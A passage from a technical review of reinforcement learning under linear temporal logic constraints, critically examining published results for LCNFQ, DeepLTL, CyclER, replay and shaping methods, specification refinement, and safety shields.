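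| Melas | Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 98 | 0.0133 | 41.0 | 4.12 | 80 |
| Coprates | LCNFQ | 2,680 | 98 | 0.1094 | 21.0 | 166.13 | 40 |
| Coprates | Voronoi, Δ = 0.4 km | 8,040 | 98 | 0.0082 | 45.6 | 3,666.18 | 3,870 |
| Coprates | Voronoi, Δ = 1.2 km | 3,140 | 96 | 0.0562 | 27.3 | 931.33 | 2,778 |
| Coprates | Voronoi, Δ = 2 km | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Coprates | Fitted value iteration | 25,000 | 97 | 0.0717 | 25.0 | 2.16 | 80 |

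### Success rates and sample counts

The success rates don't support Hasanbeig and colleagues' conclusion that LCNFQ produces more reliable policies. LCNFQ and the finest discretisation tie on both maps, and the other differences are too small to establish with 100 test runs. The 95% confidence interval is 94.6% to nearly 100% for 99 successes, and 91.5% to 99.4% for 97. If two equally reliable methods failed four times between them, the failures would be split at least as unevenly as three to one about 62% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 99% from 97% would take nearly 800 runs of each method.

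The failure at Δ = 2 km is a real difference. The cells are then as large as the rover's longest move, so most moves leave it in the same cell and the learner cannot detect any progress.

How many samples LCNFQ saves depends on the discretisation it is compared with. The learner with the finest discretisation needed 3.9 times as many samples as LCNFQ on Melas and three times as many on Coprates. At Δ = 1.2 km, the discretised learner needed only 12% more on Melas and 17% more on Coprates, and its success rates were statistically indistinguishable from LCNFQ's.

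Even the meaning of a "sample" may differ between methods. On Coprates, the learner with Δ = 1.2 km used 3,140 samples in 2,778 iterations. If an iteration is an episode, that is barely one sample per episode, far too few for the rover to cross a canyon. The figure may count cells instead of steps. For fitted value iteration, Hasanbeig and colleagues give the number of samples as

100 × 25 × 5 × (number of automaton states − 1)

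where 5 is the number of actions. This matches the 25,000 for Coprates, which has three automaton states. For Melas, with four, it gives 37,500 instead of the 40,000 in the table.

Fitted value iteration was by far the fastest to train, taking 4 and 2 seconds. But as Hasanbeig and colleagues rightly object, it needs to sample next states from chosen points, which is often impossible in practice. They overstate the contrast when they say that the competitors need careful tuning and LCNFQ needs no outside intervention, because LCNFQ's designer still has to choose the episode limit, the discount factor and the size of the networks.

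### What the returns measure

Hasanbeig and colleagues also interpret LCNFQ's higher return as a higher probability of satisfying the formula. But with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the return depends mostly on the length of the route. A rover that is certain to succeed and receives a reward of 1 after 37 unrewarded steps has a return of 0.9³⁷, or 0.0203, the same as LCNFQ's figure for Melas.

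The finest discretisation succeeded just as often on that map, but its return is about 13 times lower, which corresponds to 25 extra steps. A fall in the success rate from 99% to 97% would have reduced the return by only 2%. The returns are therefore evidence that LCNFQ found shorter routes, which is useful in itself, but not that it was more likely to succeed.

For each of the four methods that worked, the Melas return is 0.185 times the Coprates return, within rounding. Since 0.9¹⁶ is 0.185, every method seems to have needed 16 more steps on Melas than on Coprates. Four different learners would be unlikely to produce the same gap independently on two maps with different tasks. The returns may come from a shared calculation instead of eight separate measurements, so even the conclusion about shorter routes is uncertain.

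### The random reward term

With ξ a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step, LCNFQ's rewards, random term included, are

r_p = M + y·m·ξ and r_n = y·m·ξ

In the rover experiment M is 1 and m is 0.05. The switch y is 1 for LCNFQ and 0 for both competitors.

If ξ is uniform, the random term averages 0.025 per step. Its discounted sum over a long run is 0.025/(1 − 0.9), or 0.25, wherever the rover goes. A rover that reaches its target after 37 steps should then have a return of about 0.27, and one that takes 21 steps about 0.33. The reported returns are 0.0203 and 0.1094, both below the 0.25 from the random term alone.

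So these figures cannot be the returns that LCNFQ was maximising under the printed settings, or the output of its trained networks. The simplest explanation is that Hasanbeig and colleagues calculated them afterwards, counting only the final reward of 1. Such a calculation would give whole powers of 0.9, and both figures match such powers to four decimal places. It would also put LCNFQ on the same scale as its competitors, which had no random term. The program may instead have used a much smaller random term than the paper states.

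The fitted value iteration result supports the same conclusion. The printed update has no discount, so its values should be close to the probability of reaching the target, which is about 0.98. The reported value is 0.0133, so either the program used a discount that the printed update omits or the number came from a different calculation.

The random term is also unlikely to break the symmetry between weights, which is the purpose Hasanbeig and colleagues give for it. A network whose weights all start equal may never develop different ones. Noise in the target cannot separate two hidden units with identical weights, because both receive identical corrections whatever the target is. The standard practice of starting with random weights can separate them.

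The noise makes learning harder. For a rover 37 steps from its target, steps in the right and wrong directions differ in value by about 0.004, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.014. The noise affects all actions equally on average, so it cancels out over enough samples, but LCNFQ had only about one sample for every 21 square kilometres of the Melas map.

The journal paper reports very different values, 0.991 and 0.992, for two rover tasks that LCNFQ learned. Hasanbeig and colleagues present them as estimates of the satisfaction probability, again with a discount setting of 0.9. Ordinary discounting would reduce the value by a tenth after one step, so the program probably applied the discount only at rewarded steps, although the printed algorithm has a constant γ. The random term cannot have counted towards these values, because it would add 1 over 40 undiscounted steps. Training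 took at least nine hours per task, compared with less than three minutes in 2018, so the two sets of results probably come from quite different implementations.

### Continuous actions

LCNFQ has to find the action with the highest Q-value, which is easy when there are five actions. The force on the cart varies continuously, so LCNFQ cannot check every option. It could use a finite list of forces, but the list would grow exponentially with the number of motors or joints.

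For such tasks, Hasanbeig and colleagues use the DDPG algorithm, which trains actor and critic networks. The actor μ takes a state and outputs an action, and the critic Q estimates how good an action is. In the modular version, every automaton state has its own actor, critic and store of samples. Each automaton state also has slowly changing copies of its two networks, written μ′ and Q′ here, which keep the training targets stable.

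At each step, the program

1. takes the action μ_q(s) plus some random noise, so that the agent explores;
2. observes r, s′ and q′, and adds the sample to the store for q;
3. draws a random batch from that store and computes the target r + γ Q′_q′( s′, μ′_q′(s′) ) for each sample in it;
4. adjusts the critic Q_q to reduce its squared error;
5. adjusts the actor μ_q in the direction that raises the critic's estimate;
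6. moves the copies a small fraction τ of the way towards the current networks.

The actor's output replaces the maximum in LCNFQ's target. The algorithm also learns during exploration, so better policies produce better samples. As in LCNFQ, the target comes from the networks for the next automaton state. The actor for the first stage can therefore learn to finish where the second stage is easier.

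The printed algorithm omits how the agent takes a jump. An actor that outputs a force has no obvious way to choose ε_q instead. Yet one cart task, ◇□y ∨ ◇□g, needs jumps, and the trained cart succeeded in all 200 test runs of it, so the program must have handled jumps in a way the printed algorithm doesn't show.

The new method was also tested on Melas Chasma. The rover could now move in any direction, although the distance was still random. After 10,000 episodes and five hours of training, it succeeded from 98.8% of 18,202 landing positions. Testing so many positions makes this result much more reliable than the earlier 99 out of 100, but the rover still failed from about 220 safe landing sites.

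A longer task required the rover to visit 12 checkpoints in order around the rim of Victoria crater without falling in. The task's automaton has 13 states, so the program trained 13 actor-critic pairs, which took 17,000 episodes and two days. The rover then succeeded in all 200 test runs from the first checkpoint. All 13 pairs had to learn how the rover moves, even though it moves the same way in every stage.

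### One network for many formulas

Later designs return to a single shared network but describe the automaton state more usefully. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) give the network a description of what the agent still has to do. They want a policy that can follow formulas that were not in its training. A separate network for each automaton state would not allow this, because a new formula has a new automaton.

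Their program searches the automaton for routes from the current state q to a cycle that contains an accepting state. It turns each route into a reach-avoid sequence

(A₁⁺, A₁⁻), (A₂⁺, A₂⁻), …

A₁⁺ contains the sets of labels that move the automaton one step along the route, and A₁⁻ contains those that would take it off the route. For a cart that has just left yellow, the sequence is "reach green and avoid u, then reach yellow and avoid u", repeated forever. If the cart has just left green, yellow comes first.

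A small network φ encodes each set of labels a as a list of numbers. A second network ρ combines the encodings within a set A:

e_A = ρ( Σ φ(a) ), with the sum over all a in A

Because addition ignores order, the result does not depend on how the program lists the sets. A gated recurrent unit, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, then reads the encoded steps in reverse, so that the most urgent step comes last. The sequence is infinite, so the program cuts it off after the repeating part has occurred a fixed number of times. The actor receives the network's output along with the agent's observations.

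The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences, starting with short ones. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a set of labels it should avoid. To follow a new formula, the program builds the automaton, lists the sequences available from q and picks the one with the highest learned value. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. The network also learns a separate probability of jumping, which fills the gap in modular DDPG.

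This description avoids both faults of the earlier codes. Automaton states that require similar behaviour now have similar descriptions, and skills such as steering are shared across all states. In one test on a grid of letters, the shared network satisfied a formula with a 656-state automaton in 98% of runs, whereas LCNFQ would have needed 656 networks. The grid has only 49 squares, so this result shows that the method can handle large automata but doesn't show that it can do so in continuous environments.

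The continuous tests used a robot on a walled plane with coloured zones. On six formulas that the robot could complete in finite time, Jackermeier and Abate report success rates of 90% to 98%. When they replaced the recurrent unit with a small transformer that had over five times as many parameters, the success rate fell on all six formulas, in one case from 91% to 46%. Sharing a network can therefore work badly if the encoder is poorly suited to the task, even when the encoder's input describes the task well.

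They also compared DeepLTL with other shared designs:

- LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, encodes the formula's own structure with a graph neural network. It handles only finite tasks, and it succeeded on the six formulas in 14% to 93% of runs.
- GCRL-LTL, by Qiu and colleagues (2023), trains a policy to reach any single label and plans a sequence of labels with the automaton. Its success rates were 85% to 89%, but it ignores later goals while pursuing the current one and so takes longer routes.
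- RAD-embeddings, by Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2024), encode a whole finite automaton. They succeeded about as often as DeepLTL but needed more steps, for example 470 instead of 303 on one formula.

The designs also differed widely on a task that the robot could finish in either of two ways, one of them dangerous. GCRL-LTL succeeded in only 9.2% of runs because it planned its route without accounting for the zone the robot had to avoid. LTL2Action succeeded in 50.2% and DeepLTL in 79.6%. DeepLTL's learned values include the risk of entering a forbidden zone, which usually leads it to choose the safer option.

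These results come from conditions that are in some ways easier than the rover's. The robot senses the zones from a distance, while the rover learns only the label of the ground beneath it. Training also took 15 million steps, although one training run covers many formulas. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they want fast solutions, even if those are slightly less likely to succeed. They describe how to discount only visits to accepting states instead, but leave testing this to future work.

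## How the constraint narrows exploration, and when it makes reward too rare

In January 2018, Hasanbeig and colleagues argued that the formula speeds up learning because it confines exploration to the part of the environment that matters for the task. Some of this narrowing follows from how LCRL works, and some appears only in experiments. The formula can also slow learning, because LCRL gives no reward until the automaton enters an accepting set, and on a long task an untrained agent may never reach one.

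### What limits the search

In LCRL's Q-learning, an episode ends when the automaton enters a rejecting sink or the agent reaches a step limit. Stopping in a sink provably leaves every policy's return unchanged, as long as the learner values sink states at zero, because every later reward would be zero. If an untrained cart drops its pole after 50 steps and the limit is 10,000, the rule saves 9,950 steps that the cart would have spent in q₃. But the rule takes effect only after the fall. The shields described in the next section are meant to block the actions that lead to it.

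The step limit has no such guarantee. The designer sets it by hand, and the limits in the journal experiments range from 1,000 to 150,000 steps. If a task takes longer than the limit, the agent never receives a reward. The limit is still necessary because an agent can get stuck in a way that the automaton doesn't register. For example, a rover in an unlabelled pit stays in the same automaton state forever.

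A wrong jump also ends an episode. The 2018 paper adds that the agent disregards the failed run, whereas the journal version says only that exploration stops. If "disregards" means that the agent deletes the samples, it would overvalue jumps that sometimes fail. For example, if a jump from a certain state is right one time in ten, the agent would learn only from the successes and value the jump as if it always worked.

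LCNFQ's restart after the first reward keeps the sample set small and concentrates it on the route to that reward.

The automaton's stages also limit what the agent has to look for, because only some labels advance the automaton from its current state. The agent can still go anywhere in the environment during a stage, so dividing the task into stages doesn't make the space smaller.

Solving each stage separately can lower the chance of completing the whole task. In the task "reach a, then b, then c", suppose b holds in two places. The agent can always reach the near one, but from there it reaches c only 20% of the time. It reaches the far one 90% of the time, and from there it always reaches c. The best policy for ◇b alone goes to the near one, so it completes the task 20% of the time when 90% was possible. LCRL avoids this because its training targets carry value back from each stage to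 the one before.

The Voronoi learner from the rover experiments stores no cells for the second stage until the rover has reached its first target. This saves memory but does not guide the rover's exploration.

These rules don't guarantee that the agent explores only what is relevant. Until the first reward, all Q-values are zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Afterwards it concentrates on promising regions, as does any Q-learner that has found a reward. The 2018 paper contrasts LCRL with dynamic programming, which updates every state in every sweep, but ordinary Q-learning has the same advantage over dynamic programming. Q-learning's convergence guarantee also requires the agent, in principle, to visit every combination of state and action, as the journal version acknowledges.

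### Fewer episodes than with a Rabin automaton

The journal paper's main evidence for faster learning is a comparison between two kinds of automaton. Hasanbeig and colleagues ran LCRL on 29 tasks with both an LDGBA and a deterministic Rabin automaton, and recorded how many episodes each version took to converge. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Experiment | Task | LDGBA states | Episodes, LDGBA | Episodes, Rabin | Ratio |
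|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slp-easy-sml | Reach one region of a noisy grid | 2 | 300 | 500 | 1.7 |
| robot-surve | Keep visiting A and B, avoid C | 3 | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| minecraft-t3 | Collect three items in order, then reach a table | 5 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 4.0 |
| mars-rover-1 | Rover with five actions | 3 | 50 | 170 | 3.4 |
| cart-pole | Shuttle between yellow and green | 4 | 100 | 420 | 4.2 |
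| frozen-lake-4 | Visit four regions in order on slippery ice | 6 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 4.5 |
| pacman-sml | Eat two pieces of food, avoid ghosts | 6 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 5.0 |
| mars-rover-5 | Visit 12 checkpoints around a crater | 13 | 17,000 | timed out | – |
| montezuma | Fetch a key and open a door | 7 | 400,000 | timed out | – |

The Rabin version timed out on five of the 29 tasks. On the other 24, it needed between 1.7 and 5 times as many episodes, with a median of about 2.4.

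The smaller automaton cannot fully explain the savings, although Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute them to it. The task in slp-easy-sml is just to reach a region, and a Rabin automaton for it also needs only two states. Either the translation program produced a needlessly large Rabin automaton, or the difference comes from the reward, which is more complicated for Rabin automata. The paper does not give the sizes of the Rabin automata or the spread of the episode counts over its ten trials, so readers cannot use the published results to separate the two effects.

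An appendix reports a larger gap on a grid of 25 squares with the same surveillance task, where an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues needed 600 iterations and LCRL needed 50. This twelvefold difference is close to the tenfold improvement over existing approaches reported in the 2018 abstract. But when LCRL used a Rabin automaton on this kind of task, it needed only twice as many episodes. Most of the twelvefold gap therefore probably comes from other differences between the methods, such as the earlier method's need to estimate transition probabilities, or from a different way of counting iterations.

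All these figures compare one automaton with another, so they don't show whether an agent with a formula explores less than one without.

### More states than the original problem

Measured by the number of states, the formula makes the search harder. In the surveillance example, the grid has 25 squares, but its product with the LDGBA has 75 states and its product with the Rabin automaton has 150. The smaller Pacman board has 729,000 states, and its six-state automaton raises the number of possible pairs to almost 4.4 million.

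The agent can't reach all of these pairs. For example, the cart is never in the green region while its automaton is in q₁, because the automaton moves to q₂ as soon as it reads g. But a learner that uses a table or separate networks still has to explore most of the environment again for each automaton state.

The product has a larger state space than the original environment, so "narrowing" can only describe how the agent moves through the product. The agent cannot always learn in the original environment instead, because that environment's states may not record the history that the task requires.

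### How rare the reward can get

For a sequence of subgoals, LCRL gives its first reward only when the agent completes the last one. Suppose there are four subgoals, and an agent exploring at random has a 0.1 probability of reaching each one after reaching the one before it. The agent then completes the sequence in 0.1⁴ of its episodes, or one in 10,000. It has a 37% chance of getting no reward in its first 10,000 episodes, and it needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of getting one. Until it gets its first reward, it has nothing to learn from, so its chances don't improve.

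With a reward for each subgoal, the agent would find the first one after about ten episodes. Once it had learned to reach it reliably, it would need about ten more to find the second. Finding all four would take about 40 episodes, plus the time to learn each stage. In general, finding n subgoals that each have probability p takes about 1/pⁿ episodes without intermediate rewards and n/p with them.

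Long episodes can hide this problem. The agent learned the minecraft-t3 task, which has four ordered subgoals, in 1,500 episodes. But each episode could last 4,000 steps on a grid of 100 squares, where a random walk typically reaches any given square within a few hundred steps. The chance of reaching each subgoal was therefore probably much higher than 0.1.

The crater task is harder to explain. For random exploration to complete all 12 checkpoints once in 17,000 episodes on average, the rover would have to reach each new checkpoint about 44% of the time without falling into the crater. Either the checkpoints were easier to reach than they look, or the program used intermediate rewards that the paper does not describe. The same question arises for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for its rare rewards. The agent has to climb down a ladder, jump over a skull, fetch a key and climb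 back up to a door. The agent learned to open a door after 400,000 episodes, but the paper gives neither the formula nor the automaton for this task.

Danger makes rewards even rarer. If falls end half of the attempts that would otherwise reach the next subgoal, the probability of completing each stage drops from 0.1 to 0.05, and only one episode in 160,000 earns a reward.

The agent may also have an ordinary reward, such as one for saving energy, and may learn to pursue it instead of satisfying the formula. This happened in an experiment in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024). The agent moved on a plane and had to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions while avoiding blue. Small purple patches gave a bonus. When the agent received a reward for the formula only on visits to accepting states, it learned to go back and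 forth between the purple patches, which gave their bonus immediately. It collected an average of 103 bonus points per run and never completed the task.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The obvious remedy is to add rewards for progress, but careless bonuses can create new ways to earn reward without finishing the task. If the agent gets a bonus every time it enters a certain region, it may keep leaving and re-entering. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer assigns a number Φ(x), the potential, to every product state x = (s, q), and adds

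γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to the reward for moving from x to x′. If Φ increases with each completed subgoal, the agent gets a bonus for every subgoal and loses it again if it goes back to a state with a lower potential.

Over the first n steps, almost all the terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀)

With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term vanishes as n grows. Every policy's return from x₀ then changes by −Φ(x₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the episode ends early, in a sink or at the final goal, the potential there has to be zero. Otherwise the first term would remain and would depend on how the episode ended. An agent that completes three subgoals and then falls into the sink therefore loses the bonuses it has collected.

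LCRL weakens this guarantee because it uses a discount factor of 1 at unrewarded steps. An agent that completes three subgoals and then stands still forever keeps its potential, because no further discounting occurs. The shaping can therefore give a failing policy an advantage of up to the largest potential. If the largest potential equals r_p, this advantage equals one extra reward. On the probability scale, that is 0.01 when η is 0.99, and it approaches 0 as η approaches 1.

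The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not the speed of learning. A potential that steers the agent towards a dead end leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to find. A potential based only on the automaton's state gives the agent no guidance within a stage.

### Replaying a step under every automaton state

Another remedy adds no reward and makes better use of each step. The environment's dynamics don't depend on the automaton, so a step from s to s′ would have happened in the same way whatever the automaton's state had been. The program can therefore take one real step and store a sample for every automaton state q:

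( (s, q), a, r_q, (s′, Δ(q, L(s′))) )

Here r_q is the reward the agent would have received if it had started the step in q. Icarte and colleagues (2022) developed this technique for reward machines and called it "counterfactual experiences". Voloshin and colleagues use it for LTL.

In the example with four subgoals, the agent may enter the last region by chance while the automaton is still in its first state. The real sample gets no reward, but its copy for the fourth stage gets r_p, so the agent learns how to finish the task before it has completed the first stage. If it enters the last region in one episode out of ten, it gets its first rewarded sample after about ten episodes instead of 10,000. Samples that reach the third region then become valuable because they lead to a stage with a known reward, and the same then happens for the second region and the first.

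Adding these copies doesn't change the best policy, because each copy has exactly the distribution of a real step from (s, q). The learner still solves the same product MDP and only samples some parts of it more often. LCRL's reward also depends on the accepting frontier, so if the automaton's state doesn't determine the frontier, the program has to make copies for the possible frontiers too.

The technique helps less when the environment itself enforces the order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the door opens only for a player who has the key. The key is part of the environment's state, so changing the automaton's state in a sample does not open the door.

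*Do It for HER* tests counterfactual replay on a simulated car that must reach places in a car park in a given order. Each method used DDPG and had 20 training runs per task. Without replay, the car never learned the harder tasks. Counterfactual replay matched the best methods on some tasks with larger automata, but it fell behind when the target itself was hard to find. This is expected, because copying a sample cannot help if no sample reaches the target.

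### Learning from failures in hindsight

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, proposed a way to learn from the places an agent does reach when its targets are hard to find. The policy takes a goal as an extra input. When a run misses its goal, the program stores it a second time with a goal that the run achieved, so that the copy counts as a success. The agent gradually learns to reach many places, and the network generalises to the requested one. They used this method to train a robotic arm to push, slide and pick up objects with only a success-or-failure reward. They found that the method was essential for learning these tasks, and that a policy trained in simulation also worked on a physical robot.

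Ordinary LTL labels make this difficult. If a program reports only whether the car is "at A", nothing in the formula shows which other target a failed run would have hit. The first-order formulas in *Do It for HER* contain the target's coordinates, as in

(x − x_A)² + (y − y_A)² < r²

and the program can treat such constants as adjustable goals. A goal in this method is a product state, so it includes the stage of the task as well as the position. The combined method first copies a run for every automaton state and then relabels each copy with the last state it reached. With |Q| automaton states, this produces 2|Q| artificial samples for each real one.

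The combination was the best method or close to it on every task, and on the hardest parking task it was the only method that learned a successful policy. Hindsight replay alone did well where the target was hard to find but barely improved on plain DDPG on some other tasks. All the formulas describe finite runs, so these results don't cover a task like the cart's.

Unlike counterfactual replay, hindsight replay can change which policy looks best. Suppose a risky shortcut works one time in ten. When it works, the run ends on the far side, and the program stores it with the far side as its goal. When it fails, the run ends somewhere else and is stored with that place as its goal. The samples relabelled with the far side as their goal therefore include only the shortcut's successes. This is the same error as deleting the failures after a wrong jump. Samples that originally had that goal reduce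 the bias, but relabelled ones may outnumber them. The problem doesn't arise if actions have predictable results, which is probably nearly true of driving a simulated car around an empty car park.

### Rewarding progress around the automaton

Shah and colleagues designed cycle experience replay (CyclER) for tasks that never end. It rewards the agent for moving through the automaton towards an accepting state. This is difficult because an automaton usually has several routes, and some may be physically impossible. For example, the automaton for their three-colour task has a shortcut for an agent that is in the yellow and green regions at the same time, but these regions don't overlap.

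CyclER therefore chooses the route afterwards:

1. Before training, the program lists every path from the start to an accepting state and every path from one accepting state to the next, leaving out those with unnecessary loops.
2. The agent completes a run, and the program divides it at each visit to an accepting state.
3. For each part of the run, the program scores every listed path c. A transition on c earns 1/|c| the first time the agent takes it, where |c| is the number of transitions in the path.
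4. The agent receives the rewards from the path with the highest total.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a run that visits red and then green but not yellow. The path that requires all three colours at once gives this run 0, the path "red, then yellow and green together" gives it 1/2, and the path "red, green, yellow" gives it 2/3. CyclER uses the 2/3, whereas the unshaped reward would be zero. A complete round earns 1 in total, whichever path the agent takes.

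The next table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state in test runs. In Zones, a robot must keep visiting four coloured areas. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. TLTL and BHNR are earlier methods that score how close a run comes to satisfying the formula.

| Reward for the formula | Coloured plane | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
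| CyclER, with task reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Counterfactual replay, with task reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual replay, without task reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL, with task reward | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BHNR, with task reward | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CyclER was the only method that completed the tasks repeatedly, although two rounds per run is weak evidence that a robot will keep completing them forever. The comparison also somewhat favours CyclER, because in Zones and Buttons it received measurements of the distance to each target and counterfactual replay did not. All the methods trained with PPO, which is designed to learn from the current policy's own runs, and this may have disadvantaged counterfactual replay. On an easier version of the coloured plane, with two regions to visit and no bonuses, counterfactual replay learned the task, but CyclER learned it faster and scored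 higher.

On the coloured plane, the agent collected 45 bonus points with CyclER, compared with 103 when it ignored the formula. The designer controls this trade-off between bonus points and satisfying the formula with a weight λ on the formula's reward. At λ = 100 and 200 the agent never completed a round, and at 300 and 400 it completed about two. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the formula take priority if there is a gap in value between the best policies for the formula and all others, but their only method for finding such a λ is trial and error.

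CyclER can change which policy is optimal because it rewards progress in rounds that the agent never finishes. Suppose one policy always completes two of the three transitions and then gets stuck, for a return of 2/3. Another satisfies the formula with probability 0.005 and otherwise gets no reward. With a discount of 0.99 applied only at accepting visits, the second policy's return is about 0.5, so the policy that always fails ranks higher. With a discount of 0.999, the second policy's return is about 5, and it ranks higher. Without shaping, the first policy's return would be 0 at either discount.

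Shah and colleagues' guarantee is accordingly approximate. If no failing run visits an accepting state after time M, the normalised return differs from the satisfaction probability by at most ε when

γ ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1))

For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, γ must be about 0.99999. With randomised policies there may be no such M, for the same reason that Voloshin and colleagues' supremum can be infinite.

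CyclER also makes rewards depend on later events. Visiting red may earn 1/2 or 1/3, depending on which path eventually scores highest, and the agent cannot know this at the time. It also helps little when the automaton has few transitions. For ◇□x, CyclER gives the same reward as the unshaped method unless the designer supplies a measure of how close the agent is to x.

### Grading how nearly a formula holds

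Such measures of closeness are the basis of quantitative semantics, which replaces "true" and "false" with numbers. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTL for finite runs in which each label has a value between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts the value from 1, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Eventually" takes the highest value over time, and "always" takes the lowest. The paper's program turns a formula into a monitor, a small state machine with registers that store these running maxima and minima. After each step, the monitor gives the formula's current value as a reward.

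If closeness to green rises steadily from 0 to 1, a cart that has come halfway receives a reward of 0.5 for "eventually green", while a true-or-false monitor would still give it none. Once a run violates a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run. A negative value supplies the penalty for a fall that LCRL's journal version lacks.

Adalat and Belardinelli report that the graded monitors did at least as well as true-or-false monitors in their experiments, and in some environments did better and converged faster. They judged success by a graded measure of task completion, which can rank policies differently from the probability of satisfying the formula. For example, a cart that always stops just short of green, at a closeness of 0.9, earns 0.9 per step from then on, while a cart that reaches green in half its runs and otherwise earns nothing averages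 at most 0.5. The first cart earns more graded reward even though it never satisfies the formula.

The method also has a version of LCRL's frontier problem. For "eventually a and eventually b", the policy needs the registers' values as an input, because they are the only record of whether the agent has already been to a. Adalat and Belardinelli state that a policy needs only the current state of the product, but their printed definition of the product leaves out the registers.

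Graded rewards are often based on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements. In the TLTL and BHNR results above, Shah and colleagues found that both agents learned to increase their graded rewards on endless tasks without ever completing the task. They explain that a single score for a whole run doesn't show which steps helped, and that on a finite run the score is often only weakly related to visits to accepting states.

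Their own version of CyclER therefore grades one automaton transition at a time. If ρ(s) measures how close the agent is to triggering the next transition on path c, a step from s to s′ earns

( ρ(s′) − ρ(s) ) / ( (ρ_max − ρ_min) × |c| )

Because these are differences, moving back and forth within a stage earns nothing overall, much as in potential-based shaping. (The printed condition pays this amount only on the step that completes the transition, which would make the reward rare again. The accompanying text makes clear that every step towards it should count.)

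### Rewriting the specification

A program can change the task instead of the reward. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which does this for SpectRL, a language for finite tasks that combines instructions to reach one region while staying inside another. AutoSpec represents the task as a graph in which each edge is one such instruction. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a nine-room building through a middle region. Part of that region is a trap with no way out, so an agent that learns to enter the region at any point will sometimes get stuck.

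When the learned policy for an edge succeeds less often than the designer requires, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

- It shrinks the target to the part that the agent has reached and removes areas around past violations from the safe region.
- It adds a waypoint between the start and the target.
- It shrinks the starting region to the places from which the agent succeeded, which removes the trap in the example.
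- It looks for a different route through the graph.

After each change, the agent trains again, and AutoSpec keeps the first change that brings the success rate above the threshold.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. A policy's success probability on the new task is therefore a lower bound on its success probability on the original task, which is useful for a safety claim. The reverse doesn't hold, so the best policy for the original task may violate the new specification. AutoSpec outlines dangerous areas with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all recorded points. If violations occurred on both sides of a narrow safe passage, the hull can cover the passage, and the new specification would forbid what may be the best route.

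In reported experiments, AutoSpec let existing algorithms solve more complex control tasks than they could with the original specifications. But if the agent has never completed a subgoal, AutoSpec has little information about how to make that subgoal easier. It skips any edge for which the learner has produced no policy, and it cannot outline the reachable part of a target that no run has reached.

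## Preventing violations during training

With a reward built from □¬u, the agent learns to avoid unsafe states by first entering some of them. Ending the episode at the rejecting sink doesn't prevent the violation, because the pole has already fallen. A larger penalty would punish each fall more but can't prevent the first one. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, where they list the LCRL papers among methods that aim to make the learned policy safe but not the training.

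In a simulator, violations waste only computing time. The 2018 rover learned on labelled satellite images before any deployment. Hasanbeig and colleagues report its training samples, test successes and returns, but not how often it drove onto unsafe ground while learning. Violations during training can be frequent. When Mitta and colleagues trained an ordinary Q-learner with a penalty on a slippery 400-square grid, an average of 990.5 of 1,500 episodes ended in an unsafe square.

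A physical robot cannot be trained by letting it fail a thousand times. A shield can instead check each action before the agent carries it out, but this requires some advance knowledge of what is dangerous.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place a component called a shield between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies one automaton that represents the safety rule and another that is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse description of everything that could happen after each action. The abstraction contains no probabilities, and it can have finitely many states even if the environment has infinitely many.

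Before training, software combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks a label l and the system picks an action a. The software computes the winning region W, which contains the game states from which the system can obey the safety rule forever, whatever labels the environment picks. In game state g, the shield then allows the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where δ gives the next game state. A preemptive shield hands the agent this list to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces any action that is not on the list.

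In one example of shielding, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller can close it, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

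If the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, the agent never breaks the rule, however bad its policy is. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. If the tank visibly fills faster than 2 litres per second, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state". From then on, the shield allows every action and no longer protects the tank. A designer should at least make the program raise an alarm when this happens.

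The shield also has to stay active after training because the agent may still choose unsafe actions. When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent can record either a penalty or the replacement's reward for the original action. A penalty may teach the agent to avoid unsafe actions, though this isn't guaranteed, while the replacement's reward doesn't discourage them.

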